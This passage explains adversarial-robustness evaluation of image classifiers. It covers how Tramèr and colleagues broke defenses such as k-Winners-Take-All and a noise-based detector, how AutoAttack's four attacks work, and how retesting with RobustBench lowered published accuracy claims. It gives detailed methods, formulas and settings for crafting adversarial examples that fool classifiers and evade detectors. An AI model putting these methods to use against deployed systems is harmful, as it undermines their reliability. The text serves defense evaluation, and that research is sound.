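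In the other version, an ordinary classifier picks the label and only the detector for that label can reject the image. Yin and colleagues first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes. If the classifier's output is "dog", a high score from the truck detector does not help the attacker. An attack that raised only the target class's score reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

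An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR classifies by majority vote among three networks, so an attacker needs to fool only two. Tramèr and colleagues knew this but first tried a simpler loss that averaged the outputs of all three, which reduced accuracy to 1.5%. An image that fools the defense counts as a break whatever loss produced it. Consistency matters when an attack fails, because the cause may be the loss rather than the search or the model.

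### k-Winners-Take-All

Most networks pass each layer's outputs through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a function that compares all the values in a layer and keeps only the k largest:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest values in y, otherwise 0

Suppose a layer of four neurons outputs 3.10, 0.50, 2.00 and 1.99, and k is 2. The next layer receives 3.10, 0, 2.00 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the last value to 2.01, the next layer receives 3.10, 0, 0 and 2.01. Two of its inputs have changed by about 2, which can change the selection in every later layer, so the network's output jumps.

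Xiao and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even small changes to the input are very likely to alter which values the layer keeps. A gradient gives only the slope at one point, not the jumps nearby. Training still works because a small change to the weights alters the selection for only a few training images. They knew that BPDA had broken other defenses that mask gradients, but were aware of no smooth function that could substitute for their activation function. They also expected any substitute's errors to build up from layer to layer.

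In their strongest version k was a tenth of the layer's size. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.031, it kept 13.1% accuracy with ordinary training, where a ReLU network kept none. With adversarial training it kept 50.7%, compared with 43.6% for ReLU. (Tramèr and colleagues give the claim as 50.0%.)

Tramèr and colleagues found several gaps in these tests. The gradient attacks had run for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. The only black-box attacks used adversarial examples made on other networks. Such examples usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy. Xiao and colleagues had not tried any attack that queries the defended network and works from its outputs.

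Running PGD for 400 steps did not help. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Tramèr and colleagues then plotted the network's output along a random direction from an image. The output stayed nearly constant for a very short distance, jumped, stayed constant again and jumped again, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient was accurate on each level stretch but gave no information about the next one. Comparing outputs several stretches apart can show whether the output is rising or falling overall.

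Their attack made this wider comparison by applying 20,000 random changes to the image at each step, with a standard deviation equal to the 8/255 budget, and using the results to estimate the direction in which the loss rose on average. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the one with adversarial training, so k-Winners-Take-All had removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. The attack is closely related to SPSA, so the checklist's gradient-free test might have exposed the problem before publication.

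### The Odds are Odd

A classifier computes a score for each class, known as a logit, and outputs the class with the highest. Roth and colleagues observed that random noise has little effect on the gaps between the logits of a natural image. On an adversarial example, noise partly undoes the attacker's change, and the true class begins to catch up. Their detector adds noise to an image many times and measures how much the top class's lead over each other class shrinks:

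shrinkage = lead without noise − average lead with noise

The detector flags an image if the shrinkage for any class exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-10 it caught 99.1% of adversarial examples from PGD and flagged 0.2% of unaltered images. Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and used EOT, averaging the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at every step. The detector still caught 71.4%, with 4.5% false alarms, and they concluded that even an informed attacker could not evade it.

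Tramèr and colleagues looked at the two leads separately. The invented numbers below are for four images that a model labels "dog". The last three are altered pictures of cats.

| Image | Lead over "cat" without noise | Lead with noise | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural picture of a dog | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Smallest change that flips the label | 1 | −5 | 6 |
| Logits matched to a natural dog | 10 | 9 | 1 |

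PGD raises the wrong class's score as far as it can, which makes that class's lead without noise abnormally large. An attack that seeks the smallest possible change stops just after the label flips, so noise easily flips the label back. Roth and colleagues' adaptive attack averaged over noise, which dealt with the detector's randomness and increased the lead with noise. But its objective was still unsuitable because it left the lead without noise abnormally large.

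An attacker does better by imitating a natural image. Tramèr and colleagues picked an unaltered image xₜ from another class and searched for a change that made the altered image's logits z match:

minimize ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the results. When they also averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently arrived at almost the same attack. Their adversarial images matched the average logits of natural images in the target class, both with and without noise. The detector caught at most 2.2% of them, even with a threshold loose enough to flag 5% of unaltered images. A new detector trained on these adversarial images caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% when the attack targeted it directly. Repeated rounds of attack and retraining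 raised that to only 2.9%. Because two teams reached similar results independently, a mistake in one team's code is unlikely to explain them.

### What survived

Tramèr and colleagues found no measurable gain in robustness from most of the thirteen defenses, though they did not aim to reduce every model's accuracy to 0%. They write that some versions of these techniques may well improve robustness, but that a developer needs a strong adaptive evaluation to show it.

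Mixup inference kept 43.9% accuracy, but the same adversarially trained network kept 42.5% without it, so nearly all of that robustness came from the training. For ME-Net, Tramèr and colleagues removed the step that deletes and reconstructs pixels and attacked the network alone. They could not get its accuracy below 10%, although it had never trained on adversarial examples. They took this as support for the developers' idea that training on incomplete images produces a somewhat more robust model.

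Against asymmetrical adversarial training, they doubled the number of attack steps to 200 and used ten random starts, which lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They thought a much stronger attack was unlikely, partly because the defense is simple and shows no sign of gradient masking, but acknowledged that their evidence was still experimental. They also left open how well the noise detector would work on an adversarially trained classifier, where matching logits is harder. The figures in the last column of the table are also upper bounds, which stronger attacks may lower.

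### What thirteen chosen cases support

These cases show that a developer's own adaptive test can miss an attack that an expert outsider finds, but not how often this happens, because the attackers chose the cases. Tramèr and colleagues reported every defense they initially selected, so they did not hide any that held up. But they may have been drawn to defenses that looked weak. ME-Net, for example, struck them as too similar to defenses that others had already broken. They give their selection criteria but do not list the defenses they passed over.

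Even if the thirteen defenses had been chosen at random, breaking all of them would not rule out that a sizable share of published defenses are sound. If one in five were sound, thirteen random picks would all be unsound about 5% of the time. Some defenses do hold up. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in experiments, although the method scales poorly to larger models.

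The cases also cover only attackers with full knowledge of the model. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether defenses that fail against such attackers could still stop weaker ones, testing nine defenses against adaptive black-box attacks.

### The claim that nobody can automate this

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that no tool will be able to evaluate a defense comprehensively. Their main evidence is that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. They also point out that AutoAttack, the leading automated test at the time, only partly broke two defenses that their own attacks broke completely, and that it cannot be run directly on detectors.

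They add an informal "no-free-lunch theorem": for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. k-Winners-Take-All comes close to being such a defense against PGD. The theorem is a good reason not to trust any fixed attack as proof of robustness, but it is a weaker argument against automation, because a program that reads a defense's code and writes a new attack for it is not a fixed attack. The program is still a fixed procedure, so the theorem's reasoning implies that some defense must defeat it, but the same reasoning would apply to a person who follows the procedure in the paper, and people do break defenses. The theorem also guarantees only that such a defense could exist, not that anyone would propose it.

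Some of the thirteen attacks required little invention, and a program could try them in turn. The diverse ensemble lost most of its accuracy when the attack used larger steps, more steps and restarts. An existing attack on the full system broke the sparse Fourier transform defense. Matching an image's internal values to those of a natural image worked against both the noise detector and the generative classifier.

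Other breaks depended on noticing something odd and tracing its cause. The error-correcting codes had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which was suspicious because an attacker with that budget can turn every image gray. Tramèr and colleagues searched the code and found a chain of logarithms and similar functions that made the gradients numerically unstable. They also found that the code by Hu and colleagues ran PGD without the usual sign operation. This weakened both Hu and colleagues' own attack and the detector itself, which runs PGD as one of its checks. AutoAttack does not inspect code in this way, so its partial failures are weak evidence about how a program that could do so would perform.

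*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, repeated the conclusion in a milder form, saying that attacks are more effective when someone designs them by hand for a specific defense than when a tool adapts them automatically. The thirteen cases support that comparison for the tools of 2020, but they can't rule out better tools, which other researchers have since tried to build.

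## How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack is a program that runs four attacks on an image classifier, one after another, with the same settings for every model. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) because developers kept overestimating the robustness of their defenses, even when they had tried to follow the checklist by Carlini and colleagues. The checklist helps a developer recognize a badly tuned attack, but the developer still has to choose the settings. Croce and Hein thought the field lacked a procedure that works without being tuned to each new defense.

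PGD's results can depend strongly on the step size, for example. Croce and Hein attacked published CIFAR-10 defenses at a perturbation budget of 8/255, using 100 steps, five restarts and several step sizes. The table gives the accuracy of three of the defenses under these attacks.

| Defense | Step of ε/10 | Step of ε/4 | Step of 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | 44.5% | 45.6% | 48.8% |
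| Mustafa and colleagues | 17.0% | 13.8% | 4.4% |
| Zhang and Wang | 67.4% | 66.8% | 57.3% |

The smallest step works best on the first defense and worst on the other two. A developer who chose ε/10 after testing the first defense would have overstated the accuracy of the second by almost 13 points.

Croce and Hein think their program should become "the minimal test for any new defense", but they do not consider it the ultimate attack. A developer whose defense does well on it still needs to try adaptive attacks.

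### Auto-PGD

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Croce and Hein found three weaknesses in ordinary PGD: its step size is fixed, it ignores how many steps remain, and it does not adjust when the loss stops rising. In their tests, the loss usually leveled off after a few steps, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

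APGD uses its early steps to explore the whole allowed region and its later steps to improve on the best point found. The first step size is 2ε, so with a budget of 8 levels, a step of 16 levels can move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other.

Each step also carries over part of the previous one, which is known as momentum:

z = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

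Here xₖ is the image after k steps, η is the current step size and P is the projection back into the allowed region. Suppose the first step takes a red value from 120 to its upper limit of 128, and the gradient then reverses. A full step would take the value to its lower limit of 112. APGD applies three quarters of that move (−12) and a quarter of the previous move (+2), so the value ends at 118.

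At certain checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve the step size. Croce and Hein define the checkpoints as fractions pⱼ of the total number of steps, starting from p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22:

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06)

Each interval is shorter than the last by 3% of the total steps, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 steps, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With 1,000 steps, the first checkpoint is at step 220, so a longer attack explores for longer.

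APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

At the first checkpoint, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have succeeded to meet the 75% requirement. The second condition detects searches that cycle without making progress. For example, if the loss repeatedly rises slightly for three steps and drops back on the fourth, 75% of the steps succeed but the search doesn't advance.

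After halving the step size, APGD continues from the point with the highest loss so far. If it halves the step size at every checkpoint, a step size that starts at 16 levels falls to 1 level after step 70 and to a sixteenth of a level for the last step.

Croce and Hein compared APGD on 43 models with six versions of PGD, which used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. With the usual loss, APGD left lower accuracy than the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were defenses that seemed to mask their gradients, and on these PGD did best with a constant step of 2ε. Croce and Hein compare such large steps to an informed random search. On average, APGD left 54.0% accuracy, slightly less than the 54.8% left by the most successful single version of PGD. APGD's larger benefit is that evaluators don't have to find out which version of PGD suits each model.

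### Why large logits defeat cross-entropy

PGD normally maximizes a loss called cross-entropy. To compute it, the software first turns the logits z, the model's scores for the classes, into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The cross-entropy is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the image is:

∇ₓCE = −(1 − p_y) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ

If the model is almost certain of the correct class, then p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient is tiny. For example, logits of 10, 4 and 1, where the first class is correct, give probabilities of about 0.9974, 0.0025 and 0.0001. A gradient this small is still usable, because an ℓ∞ attack uses only its sign.

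Multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change the label the model gives any image, so the model is exactly as robust as before. But with logits of 1,000, 400 and 100, the second probability is about 10^−261. The single-precision arithmetic that neural networks usually run on cannot represent numbers much smaller than 10^−38, so the software rounds this probability to 0 and the first one to 1. The gradient becomes exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

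This can happen without anyone rescaling the logits on purpose. In the cross-entropy defense that Tramèr and colleagues broke, the highest logit exceeds the rest by about 200, which gives the other classes probabilities of around 10^−87. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) ran PGD with cross-entropy on a network with this defense, and its accuracy under attack was 90.2%. When they divided the logits by a million, which doesn't change the predicted labels, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9%. Using a larger step size then lowered it to 2.5%.

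### The DLR loss

To remove the dependence on scale, Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has the largest logit, logits of 10, 4 and 1 give a loss of −(10 − 4)/(10 − 1), or −0.67. Multiplying those logits by 100 gives −600/900, which is again −0.67. Multiplying the logits by the same positive constant at every image therefore changes neither the loss nor its gradient, and neither does adding a constant to all the logits.

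The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model's prediction is correct, and becomes positive only when the prediction is wrong. If an attack raises the second logit from 4 to 9, the loss rises from −0.67 to −0.11. If the first two logits then swap values, the loss rises to +0.11.

An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the numerator of the DLR loss. In the example, the multiplication changes it from −6 to −600. Its gradient does not vanish as cross-entropy's does, but it still depends on the scale, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient. Averaged over the 43 models, APGD left 49.5% accuracy with this loss and 48.5% with DLR. On individual models the older loss was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better, so DLR mainly protects against occasional large failures.

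AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which aims for a chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator has to change because the target class may have the third-highest logit. With the original denominator, a third-place target with a logit of 1 would give −(10 − 1)/(10 − 1) = −1. The result would be −1 for any logits in the same order, so the gradient would be zero. With a fourth logit of −1, the new formula gives −9/10, and this value rises when the target's logit rises. The new formula requires a model with at least four classes.

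The targeted attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class. A run succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. Croce and Hein compared nine such runs with five untargeted runs from random starts. The targeted attack was stronger on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet. On a defense by Kim and Wang, accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted attack and 35.9% under the targeted one. Some of the advantage may come from running nine times rather than five. On MNIST the untargeted attack was usually slightly stronger.

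### FAB

PGD and APGD search for any adversarial example within the perturbation budget. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2019, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. In AutoAttack, the result counts as a success if that change fits the budget. FAB works as follows:

1. Treat the boundary between the correct class and each other class as flat near the current image, and estimate the distance to it.
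2. Choose the nearest boundary. Find the point on it closest to the current image and the point on it closest to the original image.
3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, going slightly too far so as to cross the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the first point gets at least 90% of the weight.
4. If the model now gives a wrong label, save the image if it is the closest to the original so far, then go a tenth of the way back toward the original.
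5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 a set number of times. Finally, look for an even closer adversarial example on the line between the best one and the original.

The estimated distance in step 1 is:

distance to class i = |zᵢ − z_y| / ‖∇ₓzᵢ − ∇ₓz_y‖

For an ℓ∞ budget, the denominator of this fraction is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' slopes over all pixel values. As an invented example, suppose that in a picture of a cat, the truck logit is 6 below the cat logit and its slopes differ from the cat's by 300 in total. The dog logit is 9 below, and its slopes differ from the cat's by 600. The boundary with truck is then 6/300 = 0.020 away, or about 5 levels, and the boundary with dog is 9/600 = 0.015 away, or about 4 levels. FAB therefore moves toward the dog boundary, although truck has the higher logit.

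Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies both the numerator and denominator by 100, so the distance stays the same. The distance also determines how far the attack moves, so FAB needs no step size. Without any rescaling, FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% on the network where PGD left it at 90.2%.

A single run of FAB also estimates accuracy at every budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each one. If the smallest changes FAB finds for three images are 3, 7 and 12 levels, it has fooled the model on two of them at a budget of 8 levels and on all three at 16.

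Croce and Hein compared FAB with PGD on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five budgets, with 100 restarts for each attack. For ℓ∞ budgets, the average accuracy was 45.5% under FAB and 46.1% under PGD. For ℓ2 budgets, it was 35.6% under FAB and 44.9% under PGD, partly because PGD failed on a model with masked gradients. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was stronger by about one point for ℓ∞ and one and a half points for ℓ2.

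The original FAB computes a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much compute for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that considers only the boundary between the correct class and one chosen class, so the compute needed per run does not depend on the number of classes.

### Square Attack

The fourth attack uses no gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it for a black-box attacker who can see the model's score for each class. It changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help:

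1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, change each of the three colors by either +ε or −ε, chosen at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each color, choose plus or minus at random and set every value in the square to the original value plus or minus ε.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if it reduces the correct class's lead over its closest rival, and otherwise undo it.
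4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In AutoAttack, the first squares cover 80% of the image, and the attack halves this share after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the squares have sides of 29, 20, 14, 10, 7, 5 and finally 4 pixels.

Square changes work well against image classifiers because the first layer of most such networks processes small square patches. For a given number of altered pixels, a square contains more complete patches than any other shape. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on an ordinary ImageNet classifier, their attack needed 73 queries on average to fool it. A version that changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions, with a separate random sign for each value, needed 401. Starting from stripes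 rather than random noise lowered the average from 91 queries to 73.

Like SPSA, Square Attack compares the model's outputs at images some distance apart, so it can work on models that mask their gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ changes. PGD was known to struggle to fool these networks with ℓ2 changes. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 59.8%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%.

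### Settings and order

AutoAttack runs the four attacks in this order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

| Order | Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted | 1 | 100 steps |
| 2 | APGD with targeted DLR | 9, one per target class | 100 steps |
| 3 | FAB, targeted | 9, one per target class | 100 steps |
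| 4 | Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries |

Croce and Hein call the attacks "parameter-free" because they fixed all the parameters in advance: the momentum of 0.75, the checkpoints, FAB's backward step, the sizes of the squares and the numbers in the table. The user supplies only the model, the type of distance and the budget, and the last two are part of the threat model. Fixing the parameters prevents developers from accidentally weakening the test with a poor step size and makes scores for different defenses easier to compare.

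However, the fixed values may not suit a particular defense. With these values, Square Attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network, the defense that destroys its own gradients, to 20.4%. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, it reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed by hand for this defense reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

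Croce and Hein switched to the targeted versions of DLR and FAB in August 2020, according to their notes to the AutoAttack code. In their paper, they justify this choice with results on many of the same published models that they use to demonstrate AutoAttack. The accuracies are still valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, but success on these models is weaker evidence that the settings will suit later defenses.

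The code also includes a slower version called AutoAttack+, which adds untargeted runs of DLR and FAB and gives all the untargeted gradient attacks five restarts. In March 2021, Croce and Hein added a version for ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of the changes.

### Why four different attacks

Each of the four attacks fails badly on some model that another one breaks. Croce and Hein measured, for each model, how much more accuracy an attack left than the most successful of the four. In their main set of models, the largest gap was less than 12 points for targeted DLR, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy. Three CIFAR-10 defenses account for these gaps:

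| Defense | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethinking cross-entropy | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |

The first defense has the large logits that make attacks with the cross-entropy loss fail. FAB left k-Winners-Take-All at 79.3%, its clean accuracy, so it did not break a single image. FAB uses the gradient to find the nearest boundary, and this network masks its gradients. Square Attack did best on this defense but worst on the third, where both versions of APGD brought accuracy close to zero. Square Attack did even worse on the ensemble of diverse networks by Pang and colleagues, leaving 88.6% accuracy at a budget of 0.02, while APGD with the targeted DLR loss left 0.01%.

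These gaps compare each attack only with the other three. On k-Winners-Take-All, targeted DLR was 12 points behind Square Attack, but both were far from the hand-designed attack's result. Targeted DLR's small worst-case gap therefore does not mean that it always comes within 12 points of a model's robust accuracy.

Using diverse attacks also helps when none of them fails, because they may break different images. A defense by Wang and Zhang had 29.7% accuracy under targeted DLR and 29.1% under FAB, but 26.9% under all four attacks together.

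On many models, however, the last two attacks contribute almost nothing. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the results after each stage. The table shows two of their four models at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It also gives the average total number of forward and backward passes per image through the first network.

| Attacks run so far | Images broken, adversarially trained network | Cost per image, same network | Images broken, network with masked gradients |
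|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% |
| + targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% |

Square Attack accounts for half the computation on the first network because it uses all 5,000 queries on every image it can't break. On the three models without masked gradients, FAB and Square Attack together broke at most two more images in 1,000. Melis and colleagues conclude that the two attacks are not worth the computation for such models. But someone testing a new defense does not know in advance whether it masks gradients. On the network that does, leaving out Square Attack would have overstated accuracy by about 11 points. Skipping both attacks is a reasonable way to save time while developing a variant of ordinary adversarial training, but it is less reasonable when computing a score for publication.

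### Randomized defenses

A defense with a random component may classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. For these defenses, Croce and Hein changed both the attacks and the scoring. At each step, APGD computes the gradient 20 times at the same image and follows the average, which is the EOT technique of Athalye and colleagues. It runs once with cross-entropy and once with DLR, both untargeted. Square Attack keeps a new square only if it helps on average over 20 queries, and stops after 1,000 steps to limit computation.

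Croce and Hein left FAB out. It looks for the smallest successful change, so its adversarial examples lie on or just past the boundary between two labels, where a little randomness can restore the correct label. Maximizing cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class even after the label has changed, so randomness is less likely to restore it. Cross-entropy gave the strongest attack on these randomized defenses. On ME-Net without adversarial training, for example, it reduced accuracy to 21.5%, compared with 24.3% for DLR.

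Square Attack was much weaker than APGD against a randomized ensemble by Wang and colleagues. It lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 82.4% to 78.6%, while APGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered it to 48.8%. In the published code, the version of AutoAttack for randomized defenses runs only the two APGD attacks.

Croce and Hein scored a defense by running the model five times on the adversarial examples from each attack. For each image, they kept the example that the model misclassified most often, and they reported the average accuracy over the five runs. This is more lenient to the defense than counting an image as broken after a single error, since an attacker who can try repeatedly needs the model to err only once.

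## Published defenses retested with AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, with the same settings throughout, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Their results help show how common inflated scores are, which thirteen hand-picked defenses can't do. Of the models they tested, 49 were deterministic, so they always gave the same output for the same image. Developers had trained 43 of these against ℓ∞ changes and six against ℓ2 changes.

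Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported for 48 of the 49 models. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The one exception was a model by Qin and colleagues, which had 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the developers' own test, a difference of three images in 10,000. Their test ran a version of PGD for 200 steps with 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

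About a quarter of the scores were too high by more than 10 points. The true share may be larger, since AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples too. The sample leaves out some defenses because their developers did not reply or could not supply a model or code.

### Small corrections and collapses

Croce and Hein's main table covers 46 of the 49 models, and about half of these lost less than four points from their reported accuracy. Chance can explain part of a small drop, because some developers had tested only a subset of the images. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the choice of images alone typically moves the score by about 1.6 points.

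The table shows that retesting changed the reported accuracy of two defenses slightly and greatly lowered that of four others. The last column gives the accuracy under AutoAttack's first stage alone, which maximizes the usual cross-entropy loss. All the models were tested on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, except the last, which was tested on MNIST with a budget of 0.3.

| Developers | Claimed | AutoAttack | Cross-entropy stage alone |
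|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 59.53% | 61.74% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.04% | 44.75% |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 36.45% | 71.40% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 26.93% | 69.62% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32% | 0.28% | 8.16% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues | 64.25% | 0.00% | 30.50% |

(The figures for Mądry and colleagues are for the network they released, whose scores differ slightly from those in their paper.)

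The collapses have at least two causes. On the model by Mustafa and colleagues, the cross-entropy stage alone removed most of the claimed accuracy, so a well-tuned PGD attack would have exposed the problem. On the models by Zhang and Xu and by Wang and Zhang, the same stage left slightly more accuracy than the developers had claimed. Their own tests were at least as strong as a careful cross-entropy attack, and a different loss function was needed to expose the weakness. Across all 49 models, the cross-entropy stage alone gave a lower accuracy than the developers had reported on 21, the targeted DLR attack on 45, FAB on 39 and Square Attack on 17.

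These corrections changed which defenses looked best. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the five highest claimed robust accuracies ranged from 58.6% to 68.7%. Under AutoAttack, four of those five models did worse than the network by Mądry and colleagues, which had one of the lower claimed accuracies. A researcher who relied on the published scores would have spent time on defenses worse than plain adversarial training.

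A defense can provide some robustness even if its accuracy collapses on retesting. The model by Wang and Zhang still classified more than a quarter of the images correctly under attack, while a network with ordinary training usually gets none right. The defense therefore had a real effect, though a smaller one than reported. The models by Mustafa and colleagues and Taghanaki and colleagues had almost no robustness within the stated budgets.

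On one MNIST network, AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy was within 0.64 points of the true value. The network's developers had proved that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. Nobody has a proof nearly as tight for most of the other models.

### Randomized defenses

Croce and Hein also ran the modified version of AutoAttack on defenses with a random component, obtaining nine results. All nine scores fell, seven of them by more than 10 points. The smallest drop was for an ensemble by Wang and colleagues, from 51.48% to 45.56%.

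Six of the nine results are for JEM, a classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues that can refine an image through random steps before labeling it. The table shows the results at a budget of 8/255.

| Random steps | Claimed | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 41.8% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 9.9% |

Ten random steps raise robust accuracy by 28 points in the claimed figures, but by 3.5 points under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein computed adversarial examples on the version without random steps and reused them on the two versions with random steps, so attacking those two directly might reduce their scores further.

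### What RobustBench took from earlier platforms

A rerun like this becomes outdated as soon as someone publishes a new defense. Croce and colleagues therefore built RobustBench, which applies AutoAttack to new models and publishes the scores. Several earlier platforms had tried to compare defenses, and RobustBench's rules are meant to fix their problems.

Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC in 2019 as a uniform platform for comparing attacks and defenses. They averaged over attacks, reused a static attack set, and made mistakes when reimplementing the attacks and defenses. They reported a success rate of 30.4% for FGSM on an MNIST model, while Carlini reached 66% on the same model with his own implementation of FGSM. They trained their copy of the PGD defense for 20 passes over the data instead of 83, used too small a network, and mixed unaltered images into the training. They concluded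 that a weaker form of adversarial training worked better than PGD training, which contradicted earlier results.

DEEPSEC's comparison of attacks was also flawed because it tested each attack only on the altered images that had fooled an undefended model. Against the PGD defense, a one-step attack succeeded on 39% of 134 such images, and its many-step version succeeded on 16.3% of 1,000. The many-step attack fooled the defense with more images (163, compared with about 52) despite its lower success rate.

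RobustML, another platform, collected developers' claims and listed attacks that outsiders had submitted against them. It didn't run a standard attack, so a defense that nobody chose to attack kept its claimed score. Croce and colleagues found that outsiders submitted attacks too rarely for RobustML to stay up to date. Two NeurIPS competitions, in 2017 and 2018, had fixed deadlines, so they could only identify the best defenses entered by those dates.

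RobustBench runs the same strong attacks on every model and counts the model as failing on an image if any attack succeeds, rather than averaging over attacks as DEEPSEC does. It tests each model under the threat model its developers trained it for. Like RobustML, it also accepts attacks from third parties, but only as a supplement to the standard test.

### Entry rules

Developers who enter a defense must have described it in a publicly available paper and must share the trained model with the maintainers, though not necessarily with the public. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a model based on its developers' own AutoAttack results, but they mark the score as unverified and can remove it if the developers never share the model.

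The rules exclude three kinds of model:

- Models whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round the pixel values. Gradient-free attacks are usually weaker, and BPDA needs a suitable substitute for each defense, which is hard to standardize.
- Models with random outputs. EOT does not always overcome the randomness, and a model that labels the same image differently on different runs needs another definition of robust accuracy.
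- Models that solve an optimization problem for each image before classifying it, as Defense-GAN does to find its replacement image. Computing a gradient through such a search is difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues write that defenses with these features often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, unless they come with a proof of robustness. The randomized defenses in the 2020 rerun fit that description.

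Each RobustBench entry shows its AutoAttack score and the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, including attacks that outsiders submit. In 2021 the two figures were nearly identical for the leading CIFAR-10 models. The top entry, by Rebuffi and colleagues, had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% when its developers added the MultiTargeted attack.

### The warning flag and k-Winners-Take-All

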